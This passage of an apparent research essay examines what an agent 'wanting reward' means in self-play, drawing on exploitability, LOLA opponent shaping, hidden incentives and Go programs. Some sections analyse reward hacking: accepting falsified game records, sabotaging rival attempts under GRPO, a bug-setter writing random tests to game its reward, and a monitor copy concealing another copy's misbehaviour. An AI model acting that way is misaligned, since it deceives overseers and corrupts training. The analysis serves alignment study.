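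Singh's explanation is that the two agents adapted to each other's particular habits and lost the ability to play anyone else. The agents were separate networks, so the rule that $J(a,a)=0$ doesn't strictly apply, and the win rate stayed at 50% only because they kept pace with each other. Both could also collect bonuses for locks, so their average reward didn't have to be zero. Even so, comparing two agents that change together can't show whether they are getting better or worse at the game.

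Singh's description of the outcome as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow specialists can't be right as it stands. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even against every opponent, including one that moves at random. An agent that wins 21.6% of its games against a random opponent is therefore far from an equilibrium of the win-or-lose game. The pair might have reached an equilibrium of the training rewards, which don't sum to zero and so don't guarantee that an equilibrium policy breaks even. Or perhaps neither agent could improve against the other by a small change.

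Replacing the partner with the random opponent in 20% of training games largely prevented the collapse. Ten runs with this change averaged 77.1% against the random opponent, with individual runs ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. But because the agents now also trained against the test opponent, the result shows that they stay good at what they continue to practise, not that they are robust in general.

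In another run, Singh kept this change but left the network's inputs unscaled. By game 8,400 the agent was winning 97–100% of its recent self-play games, but it later won only 12.6% of its games against the random opponent. If that is right, an agent can win nearly every game against its partner and still play very badly against outsiders. The 12.6% result is puzzling because this agent should have met the random opponent in a fifth of its training games.

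These results come from one small game, one algorithm and Singh's own code, and the collapse occurred in a single run. The percentages probably wouldn't carry over to another game, but the weakness in the measurement would, because it doesn't depend on these details. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports agents that matched the expected average reward while playing far from equilibrium, so more skilled opponents could exploit them. In another experiment, the policy was close to optimal even though the rewards had not fully settled.

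### What can replace the best policy

With a single agent and a fixed environment, the best policy is the one with the highest average return. In a transitive game, it is the one with the highest rating. In other games, which policy has the highest return depends on the opponent. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) points out that an algorithm can directly maximise expected return only against a given opponent or mixture of opponents, and that the right mixture may be impossible to identify or may not exist.

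For two-player zero-sum games, the usual substitute is the minimax standard, which judges a policy by its worst case. Researchers measure how far a policy falls short of it by its *exploitability*, the average return of a best-responding opponent that plays each seat half the time. In a symmetric game this is

$$\text{expl}(a)=\max_b J(b,a)$$

Always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1 because paper beats it every time, while throwing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that exploitability is zero if and only if the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

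By this standard, the rock-paper-scissors update worked out above made the policy worse, even though the new policy beats the old one. An opponent who always threw paper could win an average of 0.25 per game against the old policy. With rock at 50% and scissors down to 20%, the same opponent could win 0.30 against the new one.

Over 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues found that methods with guarantees from game theory did not outperform well-tuned policy-gradient methods such as PPO. They tested five games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, including a version of liar's dice and a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's marks. Researchers had developed the game-theoretic methods, such as training against an average of all past policies, because many of them had concluded that plain self-play was hopeless in games with cycles.

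The main reason seems to be that, besides maximising reward, these methods limit the size of each update and reward the policy for staying random. The settings that work in such games call for more randomness than is usual with a single agent. The disc game roughly illustrates the effect. The centre of the disc ties with every other point, so it is the policy that nobody can exploit. A small self-play update from the reward alone moves an agent at right angles to its line from the centre, which carries it slightly outwards. With a step size of 0.1, its distance from the centre grows by about 0.5% each time. If each update also pulls the agent 1% of the way back towards the centre, it spirals inwards.

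Exploitability has two drawbacks as a replacement for the best policy. First, computing it exactly requires searching the whole game, so *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports it only for mid-sized games. For large games, the paper uses head-to-head matches, whose results again depend on the choice of opponents. Second, an unexploitable policy may fail to beat even weak opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues remark that finding an equilibrium would be trivial in a game where players could force a tie whenever they liked. A player that always forced a tie would never lose, but it would also never win, however badly its opponents played.

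They propose measuring a whole population of agents instead. Two populations play each other, each using the best mixture of its members, and the score is the average margin. In a game where agents can be ranked on a single scale of strength, this just compares the best member of each population. In rock-paper-scissors, a population containing only rock loses to the full set of throws by 1. A population of rock and paper loses by a third when it plays its best mixture, one part rock to two parts paper. A population with all three throws breaks even. The score rises as the population grows, even though none of the three throws is better overall than the others.

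Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. The game has many cycles, such as 5-5-0 losing to 6-0-4, which loses to 1-4-5, which loses to 5-5-0. Their new method trains each useful member of the population against the members it already beats or ties, so that it builds on its strengths. By the population measure, this method outperformed the alternatives, and the final agent from self-play came last. When they counted every agent that self-play had produced, rather than only the last, self-play slightly outperformed two of the more elaborate methods. It had apparently found useful strategies during training, but its last agent didn't retain them all. Counting every agent helped less in their second game, where self-play still came last.

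Population measures still assume that the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. When they aren't, $J(a,a)$ is no longer stuck at zero, but a higher value doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. Aghajohari and colleagues train agents on six rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. They suggest judging a policy by its return against a best-responding opponent. For three simple policies, the totals work out as follows:

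| Policy | Against itself | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −6 | −18 |
| Always defect | −12 | −12 |
| Tit-for-tat | −6 | −8 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The best response to it is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last.

Standard reinforcement learning usually learns to always defect in this game. Each update holds the opponent fixed, and defecting always earns more against a fixed opponent that doesn't retaliate. So two copies that started as cooperators could improve against the current opponent at every step while their average return fell from −6 to −12. Differentiating through both copies amounts to maximising the sum of their returns, so it pushes them towards cooperation here, though it is useless in a zero-sum game.

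The standards also conflict, and no single one can replace the best policy in every setting. The competing benchmarks DiGiovanni and Zell list include reaching any Nash equilibrium and reaching a Pareto-efficient outcome, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium but isn't Pareto-efficient. Even in zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy loses its worst-case guarantee when there are three or more players, because two opponents can change their play together.

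### What selection leaves open

In a nearly transitive game, the small margins that self-play selects for add up to strength against almost every opponent, but in a game with large cycles they may produce no overall improvement. Agents with the same reward function can therefore be under quite different pressures in different games.

The question of which motive produces the favoured behaviour remains open, as it did in the dispute between Turner and Mallen. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen's essay on that model, stresses that the motive can make a radical difference in deployment. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a reward-seeker and an agent that merely prefers paper could both beat the old policy by 0.025, and the update responds only to that margin. The lack of a best policy also doesn't settle whether such an agent has a definite goal.

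Singh ran one more variant of the painting game, which removed the reward for winning and kept only the rewards for tiles and locks. The resulting agent won 87.1% of its games against the random opponent, compared with 93.9% for an agent that started from the same random seed and was also rewarded for winning. Training had rewarded the first agent only for things that usually lead to a win, but an observer could not have known that from its win rate.

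## What "the agent wants reward" can mean when there are opponents

In self-play, a policy's return depends on the opponent, and the opponent changes whenever the agent does. This suggests an argument that "the agent wants reward" is ill posed:

1. Wanting reward means wanting more of some definite quantity.
2. In a game, how much of it a policy earns depends on the opponent.
3. In self-play, the opponents keep changing.
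4. So there is no definite quantity for the agent to want.

### Where the argument goes wrong

People often want things without knowing the facts that determine how to get them. A farmer who wants a large harvest can't tell which crop to plant without knowing how much it will rain. The best crop differs from year to year, even though the farmer always wants a large harvest. Similarly, an agent that wants to win at rock-paper-scissors should throw paper against an opponent that mostly throws rock and rock against one that mostly throws scissors, though its goal is the same in both matches.

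The argument uses "quantity" to mean both a policy's average reward, which depends on the opponent, and the reward for each outcome, which does not. A goal doesn't have to assign a fixed number to every policy. Rock-paper-scissors has no best throw, for example, but the players' goal is still clear. A goal only has to rank outcomes and, where chance is involved, gambles over outcomes. The usual rewards do both, and they make a guaranteed tie exactly as good as an even chance of winning or losing.

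Self-play differs from farming in that an agent improves its opponent by improving itself, while a farmer's learning doesn't change the weather. But a firm whose rivals copy its products also strengthens its competition when it improves, and it can still want profit. The opponent's weights also stay fixed during any one game, so how well each policy would do is well defined at each moment.

The argument is stronger when the reward function changes. In the AlphaZero variant that scored each result against recent games, the same win could earn less as the program improved. An agent trained this way might want fast wins, or to do better than in its recent games. Each is a definite goal, but "it wants reward" could describe either.

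This problem of reference also comes up with ordinary rewards. Suppose an agent can play in two styles. Style A wins 60% of games against the agent's current copy but only 30% against an older version, while style B wins 52% and 50%. In plain self-play the only opponent is the current copy, so training favours style A. The agent would play style A in training whether it wanted reward against whoever it is facing or reward against the kind of opponent it trained with. If it later recognised that a new opponent plays like the older version, it should switch to style B in the first case but would have no reason to in the second.

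Training therefore doesn't determine which opponents the goal refers to. It also doesn't determine whose reward the agent wants, since the same network may be playing on both sides. Mallen sees a related ambiguity in systems without opponents in the Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers. He thinks it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do in deployment if reward no longer appeared in its picture of the world.

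### Six things the phrase could mean

An agent that "wants reward" in a game might want any of the following:

- *Winning.* It wants to win the game it is playing, by the rules of that game. It has no view about which games it should play.
- *Expected reward.* It wants the highest average reward against the opponents it believes it faces. Two agents with this goal may play differently because they have different beliefs.
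- *Guaranteed reward.* It wants the highest average reward it can be sure of, the minimax value, even against an opponent it could exploit.
- *Standing.* It wants to rank above its rivals, for instance by having a higher rating or a higher score.
- *Recorded reward.* It wants the training system to register a high number, however that comes about.
- *Selection.* It wants training to strengthen whatever produced its behaviour, or wants developers to keep and deploy it.

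Winning and expected reward are different goals in any game with draws, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a player can either force a draw or try a risky line that wins 40% of the time and loses 60%. The risky line has an expected reward of −0.2, so an agent that wants expected reward takes the draw, while an agent that cares only about winning takes the risky line.

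Some training methods directly reward relative standing. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, has a model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, each success is 0.5 above average. If one successful attempt sabotaged the other, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the remaining success would be 0.75 above average. Mallen points out that training would select for such sabotage if an attempt found a way to do it.

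Recorded reward can mean more than one thing, because the number in the log may differ from the number the learning algorithm uses. On Mallen's account, an agent that wants the number the algorithm uses would overwrite that number even if the logged score stayed low. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, distinguishes an agent that tries to get reinforced from one that does whatever would score highly if training were still running. These two agents differ once training has ended, and also when the agent can edit the code that scores it.

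Selection differs from reward because more reward doesn't always bring more reinforcement. An action becomes more likely only when its return is above the baseline. If the baseline is accurate, the difference between return and baseline averages zero in every position, just as rating gains average zero when Elo ratings are accurate. PPO also limits how far one update can move an action's probability, usually to around 20% according to Mallen. Beyond that limit, a higher return brings no further reinforcement.

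### Choices that would separate them

Imagine an agent that understands its situation and plays a symmetric game for +1, 0 or −1. It could be given four choices:

- *A weaker opponent.* Before the next game, it can swap its usual opponent for a weaker one.
- *A forfeit.* The opponent offers to forfeit. The rules of the game count this as a win, but training gives both sides 0. If the agent plays on, it expects to win 70% of the time and lose the rest.
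- *A false record.* It can steer the game into a position that the scoring program misreads, so that it loses on the board but the system records a win.
- *Worse opponents later.* At a small cost to its chances in this game, it can play in a way that teaches bad habits to its opponent, which is a separate learner.

| The agent wants | Weaker opponent | Forfeit | False record | Worse opponents later |
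|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | No preference | Accepts | Declines | Declines |
| Expected reward | Accepts | Plays on | Declines | Accepts if it cares about later games |
| Guaranteed reward | No preference | No preference | Declines | Declines |
| Standing | Gains nothing if ratings are accurate | Accepts if forfeits count towards the ranking | Accepts if the ranking uses the record | Accepts |
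| Recorded reward | Accepts | Plays on | Accepts | Accepts if it cares about later games |
| Selection | Depends on whether training allows for the opponent's strength | Plays on | Accepts unless developers would notice | Accepts if it competes with them for selection |

In the rows for expected and guaranteed reward, "reward" means the correct score for what happened in the game. Playing on after the offered forfeit has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is more than 0. But the most an agent can guarantee in a symmetric game is also 0, so an agent that wants guaranteed reward has no reason to prefer either option. The weaker opponent doesn't matter to it either, because guaranteed reward is what it would get in the worst case.

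No single choice separates all six goals. Expected reward and recorded reward lead to different choices only about the false record, and winning and guaranteed reward only about the forfeit. Several goals also have more than one version. An agent that wants standing might want a high rating or want to be the better player, and only the first gives it a reason to accept a false record.

Most game-playing programs couldn't face all of these choices. A chess network whose only input is the board has no information about training logs or future opponents, so its behavior couldn't show that it wants one recorded result rather than another. The possible goals for such a program are winning, expected reward and guaranteed reward, along with the features of play that usually accompany them. The other goals require an agent that knows something about how it is trained, as a language model might.

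### When one network plays both seats

When a network plays a zero-sum game against its current copy, the two seats' rewards add up to zero in every game. This is stronger than $J(a,a)=0$, which is only about averages. If the network wanted to maximize the total reward its own weights received across both seats, it would have no reason to prefer checkmating, being checkmated or drawing, because each would be worth 0.

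On one reading, then, wanting reward gives the agent nothing to aim at, because the quantity it wants is well defined but nothing it does can change it. Wanting reward for "the seat I hold now" avoids the problem, because it ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. The agent wants White to win when it plays White, and it wants Black to win when the same weights choose Black's reply.

Training also treats each seat separately, making the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, although the same weights chose both. A network that didn't care who won would have no reason to play well, and training would favour any variant that tried to win from whichever seat it held. The same conclusion follows from Mallen's definition of an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which need not match one transcript. By this definition, a self-play chess game is two episodes,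 one for each seat, and an agent that wants reward on the episode wants it for the seat it holds.

The agent's total reward from a game is constant only if both players count as the same agent. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against past versions of itself, whose rewards don't go to the current weights. An agent that wanted reward for its current weights would try to win those games, but would have no reason to try in the rest, where both players use the current weights. If it also counted its past versions as itself, it would have no reason to try in any of them.

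When a game isn't zero-sum, the seat and the weights can both provide a goal, and the goals conflict. Take a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier:

| Outcome | Reward to my seat | Total to both seats |
|---|---|---|
| I defect, my copy cooperates | 0 | −3 |
| Both cooperate | −1 | −2 |
| Both defect | −2 | −4 |
| I cooperate, my copy defects | −3 | −3 |

An agent that wants reward for its seat likes exploiting its copy best. If it wants reward for its weights, mutual cooperation is best.

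Aghajohari and colleagues trained agents against an opponent that approximates a best response, so that each agent learned how a self-interested opponent would respond to its policy. In the six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to defect in the first round and then copy the opponent's last move, so two of them would defect throughout a game against each other. When they added an update that raised the two players' combined return, the agents learned tit-for-tat instead.

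The result was similar in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Agents trained with the extra update averaged 0.33 against their own copies, close to the 0.34 of two players who always cooperate. Agents trained without the update learned to exploit an opponent's self-interest and didn't cooperate with copies of themselves.

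The same question arises outside games when developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. Mallen expects a monitor that wants reward on its own episode to report the other copy's misbehaviour, because hiding it would not increase the monitor's reward and might reduce it. If the model wants its weights to stay in use, the monitor might not report the misbehaviour, because developers could respond by withdrawing both copies.

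### Influencing how an opponent learns

An agent that wants reward over many games can also get it by influencing what its opponents learn. Ordinary policy-gradient training gives no credit for this, because the opponent learns only between games.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed an algorithm, LOLA, that does take the opponent's learning into account. Write $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for agent 1's expected return when the two agents have parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. An ordinary learner, which they call naive, raises $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

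$$V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

$\Delta\theta^2$ is the step that a naive opponent would take next to increase its own return $V^2$. The step depends on $\theta^1$, because what the opponent learns depends on how agent 1 plays. LOLA differentiates through this dependence, so it updates agent 1 partly to influence what the opponent will learn. Earlier methods predicted an opponent's next step and prepared a response, but did not try to change the step.

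Matching pennies shows what this does. Each player picks heads or tails, and player 1 gets +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Let $x$ be player 1's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let $y$ be the same for player 2. Player 1's average reward is $xy$ and player 2's is $-xy$. A naive player 1 moves $x$ in the direction of $y$. But a naive player 2 will move $y$ by $-\eta x$, so the objective that looks ahead is

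$$x\,(y-\eta x)=xy-\eta x^2$$

The extra term penalises player 1 for favouring either heads or tails. Suppose player 1 plays heads 70% of the time, so that $x=0.4$, while player 2 plays heads and tails equally often. Player 1 still breaks even on average. But if $\eta$ is 0.5, player 2's next step takes it to 40% heads, and player 1 then loses an average of 0.08 per game. A LOLA agent moves back towards an even mix before this happens.

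Foerster and colleagues tested a repeated version of matching pennies in which players could respond to the previous round. Two naive learners never settled on the equilibrium in 50 training runs, while pairs of LOLA agents played it 98.8% of the time when they could compute exact gradients. In a tournament against other learning algorithms, LOLA finished near the middle at this game. Looking one step ahead made training more stable in this zero-sum game but gave the agent little advantage.

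The advantage was clearer in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the averages per round were as follows:

| Pair of learners | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA, naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA, LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The LOLA agent did better than its naive partner, but the partner also did better than it would have against another naive learner. Influencing an opponent's learning therefore doesn't have to harm the opponent. Most pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which makes cooperation the other side's best option.

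LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, and this assumption fails when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) also traces LOLA's failures to agents pressing ahead in the expectation that the opponent will comply. *LOQA* (2024) recounts that later versions changed the assumed opponent or blended LOLA with a more stable rule. Looking only a few steps ahead is another weakness. Aghajohari and colleagues found that an opponent that used search could exploit agents trained with POLA, a refinement from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), by defecting against them in the Coin Game.

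An agent can also learn to shape opponents without a formula for how they learn. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) showed this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, using two copies of a small language model, both trained with PPO. One copy learned after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, learned only after five episodes, from its total reward across them. It could also see a running count of past outcomes, which indirectly showed how its opponent was changing. The shaper learned to exploit its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken, a game in which two players head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In more cooperative games, it steered its partner towards outcomes that were better for both.

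The shaper received the ordinary reward for each round. It learned to shape its opponent because it could observe the opponent's changes and because its return covered a period in which the opponent learned. An agent with the same reward but a shorter episode would have had no training signal for shaping.

### Incentives that training hides

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner would come to adopt the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. In ordinary training against a separate learner, the incentive to make later opponents worse is present but usually hidden.

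They tested how well it stays hidden with a Prisoner's Dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the reward on the next move by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The experimenters set the algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so it should learn to defect, and with plain REINFORCE it did.

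Adding population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, often changed the result. Learners that happened to cooperate raised their own later rewards, so population-based training copied them, even though each learner's own updates still favoured defection. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

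A longer time horizon only partly explained the cooperation, which appeared even when copying took place after every move. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to go with higher reward. Q-learning can pick up this correlation without an outer process. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time, although it too counted only the immediate reward.

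The policy in the REINFORCE experiments was a single number that set the probability of defecting. It could not represent reward, its future self or anything else. Selection can therefore make something with no goal sacrifice reward now for a better situation later, so this behaviour is not enough to show that an agent wants reward over many games.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a cooperative move usually benefits a different learner. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of plain training, although it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Rotating opponents among competing agents should similarly weaken each agent's incentive to spoil its opponents. But context swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where the incentive was to change readers' interests so that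 their clicks became easier to predict.

In plain self-play, an agent can't make its opponent worse without making itself worse, because the two share their weights. Frozen past versions can't learn. So the incentive to make an opponent worse mainly applies to agents that train against separate learners. An agent can discover this incentive through ordinary training if the opponent adapts within an episode, if the agent's return spans the opponent's updates, or if an outer process copies whichever agents have done best. An agent that already understood its situation and wanted reward over many games could also try to make its opponent worse without any such training.

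### Task-setters whose best strategy teaches nothing

One kind of self-play gives an agent a direct reward for how its partner performs. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train one language model in two roles. As the setter, it puts a bug into a real code repository and supplies tests that specify the correct behaviour. As the solver, it tries to repair the code. The solver gets +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. If the bug is valid and the solver fixes it in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the setter gets

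$$r_{\text{set}}=\begin{cases}1-1.8\,s & \text{if } 0<s<1\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\end{cases}$$

An invalid bug earns the setter −1. The formula favours hard bugs, but not impossible ones. The training system usually makes eight attempts at each bug, so a bug that the solver has a very small chance of fixing will probably look impossible. If the true chance of a fix is $p$, the setter's average reward is

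$$1-1.8\,p-1.8\,(1-p)^8$$

This peaks at a $p$ of about 0.26, close to the figure of around 0.2 that Wei and colleagues give.

The seat problem takes a different form here. The total reward for one setter and eight solver attempts is highest when the solver always succeeds (−0.8 + 8 = 7.2). At the setter's preferred difficulty, the total averages about −3.5. A model that wanted reward for its weights would therefore set bugs it could always fix, while one that wanted reward for its current role would set hard ones.

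Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable setter could earn its best reward without teaching the solver anything, by holding the solver's success rate at the most rewarding level whatever the solver does. If the setter writes the tests, it can write one that passes at random with that probability. Requiring deterministic tests doesn't help much, because the setter can derive a pseudo-random result from the text of the solver's code and make an exception for the original version. Even with fixed tests, it could hide a random failure in the program and scramble the codebase so thoroughly that the solver couldn't find it.

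A setter with fewer options could do something similar by concentrating on one narrow kind of problem. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the setter can make the numbers longer as the solver improves. It could also chain moderately hard problems together and require the solver to get them all right. The difficulty stays at the level that earns the setter the most reward, but the solver practises only a small part of what its developers want it to learn.

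In a two-player zero-sum game like chess, by contrast, Wei and colleagues expect extensive self-play to explore the consequences of the rules and reach superhuman play, given enough computing power. The setter does best when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time, so their rewards aren't exactly opposed. The setter also gains nothing if the solver becomes more capable in general.

Unlike spoiling a future opponent, this behaviour doesn't require an interest in later games. The setter's reward depends on the solver's attempts at the current bug, so ordinary training can favour a random test immediately. An agent that wants expected reward or recorded reward would have a reason to write one. So would an agent that wants selection, if developers didn't notice. An agent that wanted to beat the solver would prefer an unfixable bug, even though the agent would receive a reward of −0.8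 for it.

So far the danger is mostly theoretical. Over 150 training steps, the model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues suggest that even a superintelligent setter might not find the degenerate strategies if it didn't understand the setting it was in. They also compared their reward with one that gave the setter +1 for any valid bug and −1 otherwise, and found almost the same performance. Their explanation is that a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy for the setter to learn much about difficulty. If so, training did little to push the setter toward the strategy that would, in theory, earn it the most reward.

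When its instructions simply asked for bugs, the setter fell into a habit of making trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less from them. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes worked better. For the longer term, Wei and colleagues recommend basing the tasks on large, varied collections of real code and keeping the setter close to its instructions during training. They would rather the setter never learned to play its side of the game optimally.

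## Winning as the learned goal

An agent *wants to win* if it aims for the outcome that counts as a win for its seat under the rules of the game. This usually leads to the same moves as wanting reward, wanting a large margin or wanting to play well, so only unusual situations reveal which of these goals an agent has.

A player that wants to win acts differently from one that wants reward when someone changes the scoring, as in the earlier example where the loser at rock-paper-scissors gets the +1. It acts differently from one that wants a large margin when it can choose between a safe narrow victory and a risky crushing one. In lost positions, it also acts differently from one that wants only to play well, meaning to make the moves that would be best against a perfect opponent. A perfect opponent wins there whatever the player does, so every move is equally good by the minimax standard. A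 player that wants to win will still look for the move most likely to confuse its actual opponent, while a player that cares only about sound moves has no reason to.

Winning also depends on the rules. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued that the goal of a game can't be separated from the permitted ways of reaching it. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could easily put it there by hand. "If the rules are broken, the original end becomes impossible of attainment," Suits wrote, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Out of Bounds* (2016). On this account, an agent that alters the record of a lost chess game has still lost, and has also produced a false report.

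### Giving points away

Go is a good game for distinguishing the goal of winning from the goal of winning by a large margin, because every game ends with a score. Each player gets a point for every place on the board that it occupies or surrounds, and the player who moves second typically gets 7.5 extra points as compensation. The player with the higher total wins. A program can therefore pursue points, or it can pursue the win and treat points only as a means.

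The two goals recommend opposite moves both for a player who is ahead and for one who is behind. The numbers here are invented:

| Situation | Move | Result if it works | Result if it fails | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Safe | Wins by 2.5 | Loses by 10.5 | 95% | +1.9 |
| Ahead | Ambitious | Wins by 20.5 | Loses by 10.5 | 70% | +11.2 |
| Behind | Quiet | Wins by 0.5 | Loses by 3.5 | 2% | −3.4 |
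| Behind | Gamble | Wins by 5.5 | Loses by 30.5 | 15% | −25.1 |

An agent whose goal is to win plays safe when ahead and gambles when behind, while an agent whose goal is to score points does the reverse.

Programs rewarded only for winning behave like the first agent. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that such programs choose inferior moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin. The writer Gwern Branwen points out that Go and chess programs of this kind give up territory or pieces to secure a won game, and take big risks when they are losing. Wu (2019) writes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that strong players in many strategy games similarly prefer simple positions when they are winning and complicated ones when they are losing.

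Giving up points is evidence of wanting to win, however, only when it makes the win more likely. A program that gives up five points to remove its opponent's last chance is pursuing the win. But when every available move wins, a program that cares only about the result has no reason to prefer the move that keeps more points, so it may waste some. That waste shows only that the program doesn't care about the margin.

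The goal of winning doesn't include winning soon or losing late. This indifference to timing can even change the result of a game because, as Schmidt and colleagues observe, slack moves occasionally let an advantage slip away. In their game with two kings, the programs rewarded only for the result were slow to unlearn moves that made them run out of time against a perfect player. An agent could keep choosing moves that preserved a theoretical win without ever completing it, until the game reached its limit of 180 turns and counted as a draw. Even at the end of training, these programs didn't resist for as long as possible in lost positions.

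### Rewarding points instead

If these habits come from the reward, a program trained on points should play differently. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained one by modifying Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, to predict and maximise the final score difference instead of the chance of winning. It played 1.4 million games against itself on a small 9×9 board. A new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them, so the system still chose networks by wins even though each network learned from scores.

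The program then lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, although it had been clearly ahead in several. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to enlarge its score instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost as a result. It also avoided sacrificing a few stones for a better final result. Pasqualini and colleagues found it about 1,500 Elo points weaker than a program that had trained on wins and losses for a similar number of games. At that gap, it would win about one game in 5,600.

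The program's overreaching fits a goal of scoring points, but some of its play does not. A program with that goal should sacrifice stones when doing so improves its final score. If this program's gambles lost as reliably as the amateur's games suggest, they probably lowered its average score too. So some of what looks like a different goal may just be weak play. This was also a single training run on a small board.

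*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* had given a reason to expect weaker play. A search that averages scores can prefer a small chance of a huge win to a large chance of winning by half a point. Wu's program KataGo avoids this by adding a limited reward for points to the reward for winning. Its search maximises the expected value of

$$u(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)+w\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

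where $x$ is the final margin, $b$ is the width of the board, and $x_0$ is the margin that the network predicts when the search begins. The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The weight $w$ was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 after that.

Suppose KataGo's forecast is a 30-point win on a full 19×19 board, with $w$ at 0.5. If we ignore the uncertainty in that forecast, giving up 10 points lowers utility by 0.15. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so the sacrifice is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than about 8 percentage points. Without the second term, any increase would be enough. The curve also flattens for large gains. Ten extra points for certain add 0.15, but a 10% chance of 100 extra points adds only 0.04, although both average 10 extra points.

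Wu added the points term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. None of the comparison runs in the paper removes only this term, so they don't measure how much it changed KataGo's style. The design shows that a program's goal need not be entirely learned, since the weight $w$ is a search setting that someone could change to zero without retraining the network. The search would then pursue wins alone, although the moves the network suggests considering would still reflect training with the points term.

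SAI, a Go program related to Leela Zero, gets the winning side to pursue points in another way. Schmidt and colleagues describe it as awarding imaginary bonus points to the losing side, so the winner has to increase its real lead to stay ahead. A program whose only goal is to win, but which counts its lead as smaller than it is, will play much like one whose goal is a large margin, so someone who saw only the moves could mistake one for the other.

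The way ordinary win-or-loss programs play is good evidence that they don't pursue points for their own sake. But it doesn't help us tell whether they pursue winning or reward, because only wins earned reward during their training.

### The dispute over AlphaZero

Alex Turner and Gwern Branwen disagree about whether AlphaZero pursues reward at all. Their disagreement is about what happens when a learned network is combined with search. AlphaZero's network has two outputs, one suggesting moves and the other predicting who will win. Before choosing a move, the program explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move $m$ with the highest value of a formula that Wu gives for KataGo as

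$$V(m)+1.1\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{m'}N(m')}}{1+N(m)}$$

Here $P(m)$ is the probability that the network gives the move, $N(m)$ is how often the search has already tried it, and $V(m)$ is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through it. The second part of the formula sends the search towards moves that the network gives a high probability but that the search has not tried often. The evaluation is the network's prediction unless the line reaches the end of a game, in which case the search uses the actual result.

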